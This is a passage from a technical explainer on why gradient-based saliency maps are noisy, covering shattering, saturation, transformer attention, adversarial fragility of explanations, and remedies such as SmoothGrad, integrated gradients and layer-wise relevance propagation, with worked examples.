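A skip connection lets the gradient bypass a layer for every input. In the residual network, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by 1 + 1 = 2, with one part from the skip connection and one from the neurons. It multiplies the covariance between gradients at different inputs by only 1 + 1/2, because half of the neurons' part is shared, so the correlation falls to 3/4 of its value with each layer. Batch normalisation slows this decay further. Activations in a residual network grow with depth, and normalising them makes each later layer's own contribution smaller relative to the skip connection. In plain networks, batch normalisation speeds the decay. Without it, most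 neurons in the deep layers were either on for every input, and so behaved like linear units, or off for every input, and so contributed nothing. With it, most were on for about half the inputs, which produced more switching.

The proof doesn't require the number of regions to grow exponentially, so these results are consistent with the finding that typical networks don't have exponentially many regions, even though Balduzzi and colleagues connected shattering to that growth. A single layer of 1,000 neurons and a network with 20 layers of 50 have roughly the same number of boundaries along a line. In the single layer, about 500 neurons are on, so one neuron switching on or off changes about 0.2% of the active paths. In the deep network, about 25 neurons are on in each layer, and every active path must go through one of them, so one switch changes about 4% of the paths. The deep network's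 gradient therefore changes about as often as the single layer's, but each change is 20 times as large.

These theorems assume fully connected layers with random weights, and they describe "typical" pairs of inputs, where a quarter of the neurons are active for both. Two nearly identical images share far more active neurons. If 95% of the active neurons in each layer stay on, the same counting gives a correlation of 0.95ᴸ for a plain network with L layers, or 0.29 at 24 layers and 0.08 at 50. Depth still causes shattering for inputs this similar, but much more slowly than the formula for typical pairs suggests. The formula also implies that gradients with respect to units near the output should be less noisy than gradients with respect to the input, because they pass through fewer layers.

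Balduzzi and colleagues checked the effect on convolutional networks of up to 50 layers using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The gradients lost their structure much faster with depth in networks without skip connections. The researchers expected shattering to decrease during training, but their analysis covers only the start of training.

### Trained networks

Later measurements only partly support that expectation. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) estimated the number of regions in small spheres around training images, test images and random points. The estimates tended to fall in the first several epochs (passes through the training data) and then rise. This matches the MNIST results and suggests that early training makes a network smoother around its data, while later training undoes some of that smoothing.

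Measurements show that gradients can still be very unstable. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) tested a trained weather-forecasting network on a regional map. They computed the gradient of predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to the wind high in the atmosphere, then added noise to the wind. The noise changed the prediction by only about 1%, but it moved the areas of high gradient elsewhere on the map. For explaining a forecast, this shift is worse than random speckle because the displaced area still looks like a coherent explanation.

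### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLUs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, criticized many attribution methods for relying on untested explanations of the noise, including discontinuous gradients. They proposed that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. If a background feature produces a positive sum in some neuron at each layer, those neurons connect that part of the background to the output and give it a nonzero gradient.

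Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a network on these images. Test accuracy hardly changed. The patch carried no information about the class, but the saliency maps were still nonzero on it. In a second experiment, they took 100 images, marked the object in each by hand or by mask, and set activations inside the network to zero in random order. Removing object activations reduced the lead of the correct class more than removing background activations did, yet the background appeared in the feature maps about as readily as the objects. This last observation is the weakest part of the argument because they judged it by eye and left the measurement for later work.

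They also traced gradients back through Inception v4, a deep image classifier. Scores in plain background areas were fairly small in the upper layers and grew toward the input. They attributed this growth to repeated multiplication.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found a related effect with a cleaner test. Each image had two blocks, one above the other. One contained a handwritten digit that determined the class, and the other contained a fixed, uninformative pattern. The digit was in the top block in some images and the bottom block in others. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The network has learned to respond to digits in both positions, so its output is also sensitive to changes in the block without the digit. They proved that leakage also occurs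 in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. Leakage can therefore make saliency scores misleading even without depth or shattering.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient, changes the backward pass at each ReLU. It passes on the signal R arriving at a neuron with activation a only if

a·R > τ,

where τ is a threshold. The product a·R is the neuron's activation × gradient score, so the rule discards neurons with low scores before they can affect the input. The threshold is a percentile of the scores in each layer, often the 98th. At τ = 0 the rule is the same as guided backpropagation, apart from a final multiplication by the input.

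The maps look much cleaner, but the rule can discard real effects. In the example network at (2, 1), h₁ has a score of 2 and h₂ a score of 3. A threshold of 2.5 removes h₁, so the signal at the input becomes (1, 1) and the final scores become (2, 1). The score for x₂ is now positive even though x₂ lowers the output, because it does so through h₁.

### Pooling and strided convolution

Some of the speckle in image maps comes from the way networks shrink images. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 × 2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient of the summed output is −1 for one pixel in every block of four and 1 for the other three, which makes a regular grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by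 all four weights and have a gradient of 2. The example has no ReLU, so non-linearity cannot be the cause of the pattern.

Max-pooling is non-linear and adds its own instability. If two neighbouring activations are 1.00 and 1.01, the backward pass sends the whole signal to the second, but raising the first by 0.02 would send it all to the first. Average pooling would split the signal evenly in both cases.

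In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) broke gradient maps down into spatial frequencies to measure how much of each map consists of fine detail. In ResNet50, a widely used residual network, the amount of fine detail rose sharply at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced it. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, which suggests that the architecture is the cause and counts against any simple claim that training removes the noise.

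### Directions that real data never take

Training constrains a network's output only on inputs like those in the training data. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the gradient includes slopes in directions that lead out of that part.

Suppose that two pixels are always equal in the training data, and that the correct output is their shared value. These three functions all fit the data perfectly:

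| Function | Gradient |
|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 10·x₁ − 9·x₂ | (10, −9) |

All three functions have the same slope for changes that keep the pixels equal. But the gradient of the third function is dominated by its response to differences between the pixels, which never occur in the data. Shattering cannot explain this because all three functions are linear, so this is another source of misleading scores.

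Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) made the idea precise in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* by treating the data as lying on a smooth surface, or manifold, in the input space and splitting the gradient into parts along and perpendicular to that surface. They proved that for very small random noise, the perpendicular part's share of the squared gradient equals the share of the squared change in output that comes from noise perpendicular to the surface. A network therefore has gradients along the data surface only if it is insensitive to changes that lead off it. In the table, the perpendicular share is zero for the second function and 99.7% for the third. Among the trained networks they tested, those less sensitive to such changes tended to have gradients that looked more like the objects in the images. This helps explain why adversarial training, which trains networks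 to resist small input changes chosen to mislead them, tends to produce cleaner maps.

### Saturation

A gradient can also be misleading without being noisy. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

at x = 2, with 0 as the reference. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is responsible for the entire output. The gradient is also zero at 1.9 and 2.1, so the score is perfectly stable and wrong as a measure of contribution.

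Sarpong and Commey point out that saturation and shattering need different remedies. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input can smooth out shattering. Under saturation, however, all the copies would lie on the flat part of the function, so the average would still be zero. To correct for saturation, the average has to include points along the path from the reference to the input. A gradient map that barely changes when noise is added to the image may therefore still omit important features.

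### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have skip connections around every layer, which should limit shattering. But they contain operations that can make gradients vanish or jump. The main one is the softmax in each attention head, which converts a score for each position in the text into attention weights that add up to one.

When one score is far above the others, the softmax saturates. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) shows that if the largest of n scores exceeds all the others by Δ, the weights on the other positions add up to at most (n − 1)·e^(−Δ). For 1,024 positions and a lead of 15, this bound is about 0.0003. The derivative of the largest weight with respect to its own score is then also at most about 0.0003, even if the output depends heavily on that position.

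The softmax can be very sensitive when scores are nearly tied. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) shows that its gradient can scale as 1/T, where T is the temperature. The scores are divided by T, so a smaller T makes the weights more sharply peaked. For two positions whose scores differ by g, at T = 0.1, the derivative of the first weight with respect to g is 2.5 at a tie and about 0.0005 at g = 1. A sharp softmax therefore saturates for most inputs and produces large, unstable gradients for the few that are close to a tie. Essafouri and colleagues add that there is no fixed limit to how much self-attention can amplify a small change in its input, and that noise can switch attention from one group of positions to another.

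Attention can also hide the importance of duplicated information. Suppose two positions both carry the value 1 and a third carries 0, with attention scores of 5, 5 and 0. The head outputs about 0.997. Removing one of the first two positions lowers this by only 0.003, because the softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the derivative with respect to either score is about 0.002. Removing both takes the output to 0. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and reports that it makes gradient methods underestimate important components. Its method, GIM, computes the backward pass as if the softmax had a higher temperature. In the summary given by *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the underlying claim is that saturated attention softmaxes are a major reason gradient attribution fails in language models. The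 three-position example, though, is a problem of interaction, like max(x₁, x₂).

Layer normalisation causes another kind of cancellation. It rescales the activations at each position to a standard size, so multiplying them all by k doesn't change the layer's result (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If the network's output f depends on a set of activations x only through such a layer, then f(kx) = f(x). Differentiating with respect to k, as in the proof for ReLU networks without biases, gives Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = 0. Many language models apply a normalisation layer just before computing the logits, so the activation × gradient scores of the final vector entering that layer add up to zero no matter how large the logit is. GIM and some versions of LRP avoid this by treating the rescaling factor as a constant.

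Transformer language models often produce very large activations at the first position in the text, which makes it harder to compare gradients from different places in the model. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) traced the gradient of the training loss backwards through individual layers. At positions with these activations, the gradient grew sharply inside a layer, then shrank before rejoining the main path through the skip connections. The same position can therefore have a huge gradient at one point in a layer and an ordinary one a step later, which is a reason not to rank units from different points in the layer by raw gradient alone.

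### Fragility and curvature

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much small changes to an image alter its saliency map. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, a change that is hard to see. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This was true of plain gradients, and of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which are designed to avoid saturation. The overall location of the high scores changed much less, so the general area may still be informative even though a single pixel's rank means very little.

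Deliberate changes to the image disrupted the scores more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for small alterations that moved the centre of the high scores as far as possible without changing the predicted class. In a separate attack, they chose a region in advance and altered the image to raise the scores there. In one picture, this moved the high scores from a truck to a cloud above it.

To explain this, they used the Hessian H, the table of all second derivatives of the output. A small change δ in the input changes the gradient by approximately H·δ. For a single neuron with weights w followed by a smooth function g, the relative change in every score is

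(w·δ)·g″/g′.

Suppose w has length 1 and its D weights are equal in size. If each input changes by +ε or −ε at random, w·δ is typically about ε in size. If each sign is chosen to match the sign of the weight, w·δ is ε·√D. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √D is about 388, which helps explain why targeted changes work so much better than random ones. The ranking of the inputs changes when neurons with different weights respond differently. A single neuron cannot change the ranking, because all its scores grow or shrink by the same factor.

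Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the entire map. They altered a picture of a dog almost invisibly so that its map matched that of a cat picture, while the network's outputs stayed nearly the same. They repeated this with 100 randomly selected images for each of six attribution methods on the image classifier VGG-16, and the predicted class never changed. LRP was one of the six methods, so replacing the gradient does not by itself remove the problem.

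Their explanation concerns the surface formed by all inputs that give the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can change direction while the output stays constant only if the surface bends. For example, the two inputs at the start of this section both lie on the line f = 2.01, which has a corner at x₁ = x₂ = 1.005. A ReLU network's surfaces are flat pieces joined at such corners, where the curvature is infinite.

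Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit on the change for networks that use softplus, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz)), a rounded version of ReLU that becomes sharper as β increases. (This β has nothing to do with the one in residual networks.) Between two points on the surface, the gradient's direction changes by at most

β·C·d,

where d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. With softplus at β = 1 in place of the ReLU in h₁, the gradients at the two opening inputs are about (1.995, 0.005) and (2.005, −0.005), which are almost equal. But the output is now 3.39 at both inputs instead of 2.01, so these smoother gradients describe a different function.

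### Does the noise belong to the method or the model?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the maps, arguing that a gradient correctly measures sensitivity at one exact input, and that if it changes completely nearby, the network itself is fragile. *SmoothGrad* also considered whether the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues took their random-patch experiment as evidence against this, because the maps highlighted pixels that could not help with the task. But the experiment doesn't show that the gradient was wrong, because a network can respond slightly to a useless patch, and a nonzero gradient then correctly measures its sensitivity.

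The noise therefore describes the model's sensitivity to small changes in the input, but the evidence suggests it is less informative about the model's response to larger changes. Muzellec and colleagues used gradients to predict how a network's output would change when they altered its input, then repeated the predictions after removing the fine detail from the gradients. The errors were almost the same as with the full gradients, and smaller than with shuffled, random or zero gradients, so most of the fine detail added little to the predictions.

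Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, also object that the gradient is only a tangent to the network's function. They recomputed the gradient repeatedly while blurring low-scoring pixels and strengthening high-scoring ones. In a photograph of two dogs, the ordinary gradient gave both dogs high scores for both "English springer" and "Border collie", while their method connected one dog with each breed. For some other images, the first gradient already pointed in the right direction. The comparison is suggestive at best, because they judged the results on a few pictures and their procedure changes the image as it runs.

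The opening example supports the same distinction. Both gradients are exact, and each correctly predicts the effect of changing x₂ by 0.001. Their predictions differ for setting x₂ to zero, where ablation shows that the second gradient is almost exactly right and the first has the wrong sign. This error can't be detected from the first gradient alone. Recomputing it at a few slightly different inputs would show that the scores are unstable, but only ablation shows which score correctly predicts the effect of setting x₂ to zero.

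## Reducing the noise by averaging gradients

When the gradient changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, averaging it over many inputs gives a steadier score. SmoothGrad does this with noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients (IG) averages along a path from a reference input to the actual input, which helps when the output has saturated and the gradient is close to zero.

### SmoothGrad

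To compute SmoothGrad for an image, add a random number to every pixel, compute the gradient of the class logit for this noisy copy, repeat with fresh noise, and average the n results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ).

The noise εₖ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad* recommends a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little visible change in the maps beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) still uses 10% noise and 50 copies. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass.

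The SmoothGrad paper chose these values by eye, since there were no correct answers to compare the maps with. It also inspected maps for 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's more coherent than those of plain gradients or IG. This coherence is weak evidence that the scores are right, because guided backpropagation produces clean pictures too.

There is a better argument for the method. Let f_σ(x) be the network's average output when its input is x plus noise. Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average output is the average of the slopes:

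∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

With enough copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the exact gradient of f_σ, a smoothed version of the network.

In the two-unit network f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), adding noise with σ = 0.1 to both inputs gives x₁ − x₂ a standard deviation of about 0.14. The neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is then on in about 53% of the noisy copies of (1, 0.99) and 47% of the noisy copies of (1, 1.01).

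| Input | Gradient | Expected SmoothGrad | f | f_σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | (1, 1) | (1.94, 0.06) | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| (1, 0.99) | (3, −1) | (2.06, −0.06) | 2.01 | 2.11 |

The jump of 2 in each derivative shrinks to about 0.11, and the smoothed output stays fairly close to the original one.

These are expected values, and 50 copies only estimate them. The gradient at each copy is either (1, 1) or (3, −1), so each derivative has a standard deviation of about 1, and an average of 50 has a standard error of 1/√50, or about 0.14. That is larger than the remaining difference between the two inputs. At (1, 0.99), about 30% of runs would give x₂ a positive score instead of a negative one. Putting −0.06 two standard errors below zero would take roughly 1,300 copies. Running SmoothGrad twice with different noise is an easy way to see how much of a map is sampling error.

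Even the exact average can measure contribution poorly. At (1, 0.99), multiplying the expected gradient by the input gives x₂ a score of −0.06, but setting x₂ to zero raises the output by 0.99. The score is stable but far too small in magnitude, because SmoothGrad averages a gradient that predicts this effect well with one that has the wrong sign.

### Squares and variances

Two variants of SmoothGrad replace the average of the signed derivatives. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the SmoothGrad-Squared score is the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score.

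In the example, the derivative for x₂ is always 1 or −1, so its mean square is 1 even though its signed average is close to zero. The mean square for x₁ is about 5. VarGrad measures how much a derivative varies, not its average, so it gives both inputs a score of about 1 because their derivatives fluctuate equally. In a linear model the derivatives are constant, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, whatever its weight.

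### What the choice of noise changes

The noise level σ determines which features of the function remain after averaging. A sine wave A·sin(ωx) has a derivative with amplitude A·ω, so taking gradients amplifies rapid variation. Averaging over the noise multiplies that amplitude by e^(−ω²σ²/2), which suppresses the highest frequencies. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) point out in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that the combination is a band-pass filter, which emphasises a middle band of frequencies whose position depends on σ.

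The ranking can depend on that band. Take

f = sin(x₁) + 0.1·sin(50·x₂) at (0, 0).

The gradient is (1, 5), so x₂ ranks first. With σ = 0.05, SmoothGrad gives about (1, 0.22), which ranks x₁ first. The smoothed ranking is more useful if the inputs vary widely, because x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.1 from its present value. But if both inputs vary by only 0.03 in practice, x₂ can move the output by 0.1 and x₁ by only 0.03, so smoothing has removed a real effect. Choosing σ therefore requires knowing which changes in the input matter to the question.

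Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that users may adjust σ until the map agrees with what they expected. They suggest choosing σ with a formula that measures how well the filter matches the network's frequencies, or combining maps from several noise levels. They also prefer squared gradients because signed ones can cancel, as they nearly do for x₂ in the two-unit network. But their claim that noise filters squared gradients in the same way as signed ones looks wrong. Squares cannot cancel, so for the sine wave their average settles at A²ω²/2 under heavy noise, however high the frequency. In the example with σ = 0.05, the average squares are about 1 for x₁ and 12.5 for x₂, so squaring keeps the rapid variation that averaging signed gradients removes.

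*SAM* (2020) compared SmoothGrad maps made from 50 copies of an image with maps made from 100 to 800 copies. The maps were almost identical for classifiers with adversarial training, but depended more on the number of copies for ordinary classifiers. They were also highly sensitive to σ. A setting that works for one network may therefore not suit another.

Adding noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel already has the lowest valid value, so half of its noisy values fall below it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) put the share of out-of-range values at up to about 12.6%. Even when every value is valid, a photograph covered in random speckle is unlike most training images, so the average includes gradients from regions where training did little to constrain the network.

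Pixel-by-pixel averaging also assumes that noise changes the size of the scores but not the location of the high ones. In the weather-forecasting network of Essafouri and colleagues, mild noise shifted the centre of the scores by 10 to 15 km on average, and by up to about 115 km for forecasts five steps ahead. Averaging maps that shift like this blurs a feature across several places.

Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, takes the absolute values of each map, scales them to sum to one, and treats the result as a pile of sand. It then finds the pile that takes the least total work to reshape into all the others, where work grows with the square of the distance the sand moves. If one map puts everything at position 2 and another at position 4, ordinary averaging splits the score between 2 and 4, while WassersteinGrad puts it all at 3. This makes sense if both maps show the same feature in slightly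 different places, but if they show two separate features, it highlights a position that neither gradient picked out. WassersteinGrad took about twice as long as SmoothGrad and scored 0.762 against 0.757 on a test of faithfulness for five-step forecasts, a difference well within the standard errors of about 0.016. The evidence in its favor is therefore mainly its stability, in one weather model.

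### Integrated gradients

For IG, choose a reference input x′ and draw a straight line from it to the actual input x. Compute the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, average the results, and multiply each feature's average by the distance that feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Averaging the gradient along the path from zero to the input corrects the saturation problem in the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

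IG scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's derivative times the change in that feature. Each feature's score is the total of its contributions over all the steps, so the scores together equal the whole change in output.

Completeness also provides a check on the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total of the attributions within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding steps if the total is too far off.

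The method has uncovered faults in networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, IG showed that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards "yes or no". In a chemistry model, several atoms received identical scores even though they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds.

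### Why integrated gradients can keep the jump

In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input leaves the same neurons on, so IG with a zero reference averages identical gradients and equals gradient × input. In the two-unit network, IG keeps the jump in full. The table shows what happens with other references:

| Reference | IG at (1, 0.99) | IG at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −0.99) | (1, 1.01) |
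| (0.5, 0) | (1.50, −0.99) | (1.48, −0.97) |
| (0, 0.5) | (1.04, 0.47) | (1.00, 0.51) |
| Average of the last two rows | (1.27, −0.26) | (1.24, −0.23) |

The line x₁ = x₂, where h₁ switches, passes through zero, so the paths from zero to the two inputs run entirely on opposite sides of the line. The paths from (0.5, 0) both run almost entirely on one side, so their averages nearly agree. The averages also nearly agree for paths from (0, 0.5), but x₂ then gets a positive score instead of a negative one. Moving the reference away from zero therefore makes the scores stable but doesn't show whether x₂ raises or lowers the output.

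Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. An output near zero is not enough on its own, because a photograph with a tiny adversarial change can also have an output near zero for a class, and its details would distort the scores if it were used as the reference.

Expected gradients averages IG over many references, usually drawn from the training data, instead of using a single one. The last row of the table is a small example with two references. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus the average output for the references. The scores therefore describe how the prediction differs from a typical one, but they still depend on which references are used.

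### How far the axioms justify the method

Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG by listing axioms that a good score should satisfy. Besides completeness, these require that a feature the network ignores scores zero, that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of the two networks' scores, and that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Replacing the straight line with another path keeps these properties. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that only symmetry may fail, which requires two interchangeable features with equal values to get the same score.

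The original paper claimed that only path methods satisfy its axioms, and that only the straight line guarantees symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They restore uniqueness in four ways, using different axioms. One of these axioms forbids negative scores when the output never falls along the path from the reference to the input.

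Someone who rejects an axiom can reasonably prefer another method. For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero reference, IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the entire path. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

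### Integrated gradients for hidden units

The original formula scores inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish three ways of extending it to hidden units, which can give different results:

- **Conductance** moves the input along the path. At each step, it multiplies the gradient with respect to the hidden unit by the change in that unit's activation, and then adds up the steps.
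- **IG-inputs** also moves the input, but averages the gradient first and multiplies by the unit's total change at the end.
- **IG-activations** keeps the input fixed and moves the hidden unit itself from its reference value to its actual value.

Suppose h₁ = x, h₂ = x² and f = h₁·h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, f also rises from 0 to 1.

| Version | h₁ | h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
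| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Conductance scores sum to the change in output because they account for when each unit changes along the path. IG-inputs ignores this timing and so loses completeness, because h₂ changes mostly late, when the gradient is largest. Applying IG-activations to one unit at a time gives the exact effect of setting that unit alone to its reference value, since either factor can bring the product to zero. However, each unit then needs its own set of passes, which removes the advantage over ablation. Moving both units together takes fewer passes and gives each a score of 1/2, but only the sum of the scores is exact.

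Arora and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled version, but recent benchmarks use the other two. In their own experiments, they used IG-activations with ten backward passes and usually got better results from RelP, an LRP-based method that needs only one. A result for "integrated gradients" on hidden units is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

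A complete score describes the change from the reference, which may reveal nothing about the function near the input. Take two functions of a single input, with zero as the reference and x = 2:

- f(x) = x/2
- g(x) = 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that.

Both f and g rise from 0 to 1 between the reference and the input, so any complete method gives x a score of 1 for both. But a slight increase in x from its input value raises f and lowers g.

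Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires the reference, or some of the references, to lie outside the range of values in question. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

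Under these conditions, suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two ways the output might respond to that feature near the input, such as rising or falling. For any decision rule, the worst-case chance of correctly detecting one behaviour is no higher than the worst-case chance of reporting it falsely, so no rule has better worst-case performance than a coin flip.

The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks without biases, because they cannot represent functions like g and so fail the second condition. In such a network, with a zero reference, dividing a feature's IG score by its value gives the exact derivative, so the score does reveal local behaviour.

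The result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not rule out the plain gradient, which is not complete and which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always detects sensitivity to small enough changes. Contribution scores also remain valid as measures of contribution, since x did move both f and g from 0 to 1, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what a small change would do.

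The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could be used to predict two things about changes within 10% of a feature's range: whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. IG and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests scored single pixels, so the methods may still give useful information about larger regions.

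Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that, if the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a possible watermark would detect a 1% effect on the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

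*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. Equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated group, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may be wrong for another. Averaging gradients within a single model cannot remove this disagreement between models.

### Training a smoother network

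Changing how the network is trained can also reduce the need for averaging. *SmoothGrad* found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that adding noise both during training and at explanation time gave the most coherent maps.

Adversarial training has a similar effect. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that it concentrated the scores on fewer pixels and made the maps more stable when they added noise to the image. But the maps became less stable by another measure, relative output stability, which compares the change in a map with the change in the logits. To counter this, they added a smoothing block near the start of the network. It blurs each feature map, combines the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals.

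These are their results for plain gradients, with accuracy on unaltered images:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| | Output instability (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| | Output instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
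| ImageNette | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| | Output instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered almost none of the lost stability on CIFAR-10, so Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that it restores stability is too generous for that dataset. Ordinary training still had the lowest output instability on all three datasets. Smoothing did make the maps more stable under added noise, and they did at least as well as maps from ordinary training on a test of whether the highest-scoring pixels drove the prediction.

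They also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the average rating for "sufficient information to understand the model's decision" rose from 2.08 with ordinary training to 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and then 3.14. These ratings measure how convincing the maps looked. The students trusted the adversarially trained networks more even though those networks were less accurate on ordinary images.

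Accuracy falls by nearly 30 percentage points on ImageNette, which may be worth accepting only where resistance to adversarial changes is valuable in itself. Retraining also produces a different network, so its cleaner maps cannot explain decisions the original network has already made.

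## Replacing the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the output instead of computing its derivative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts with the output to be explained, usually a logit, and splits it among the units of the last hidden layer. It then splits each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues down to the input. A unit's total share is its relevance, and one backward pass computes this for every hidden unit and input feature.

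The simplest way to split a neuron's relevance is in proportion to what each input contributed to its sum. If input i has value xᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is xᵢ·wᵢⱼ. With zⱼ for the neuron's whole sum, including the bias, input i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

This is the 0-rule. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from each.

The network f = 2h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), outputs 5 at (2, 1). Neuron h₁ contributes 2 of this and h₂ contributes 3, so their relevances are 2 and 3. Inside h₁, x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes −1 to a sum of 1. Their shares are 200% and −100% of h₁'s relevance, so x₁ receives 4 and x₂ receives −2. Inside h₂, x₁ contributes two thirds of the sum and x₂ one third, which adds 2 to x₁'s relevance and 1 to x₂'s. The final scores are (6, −1).

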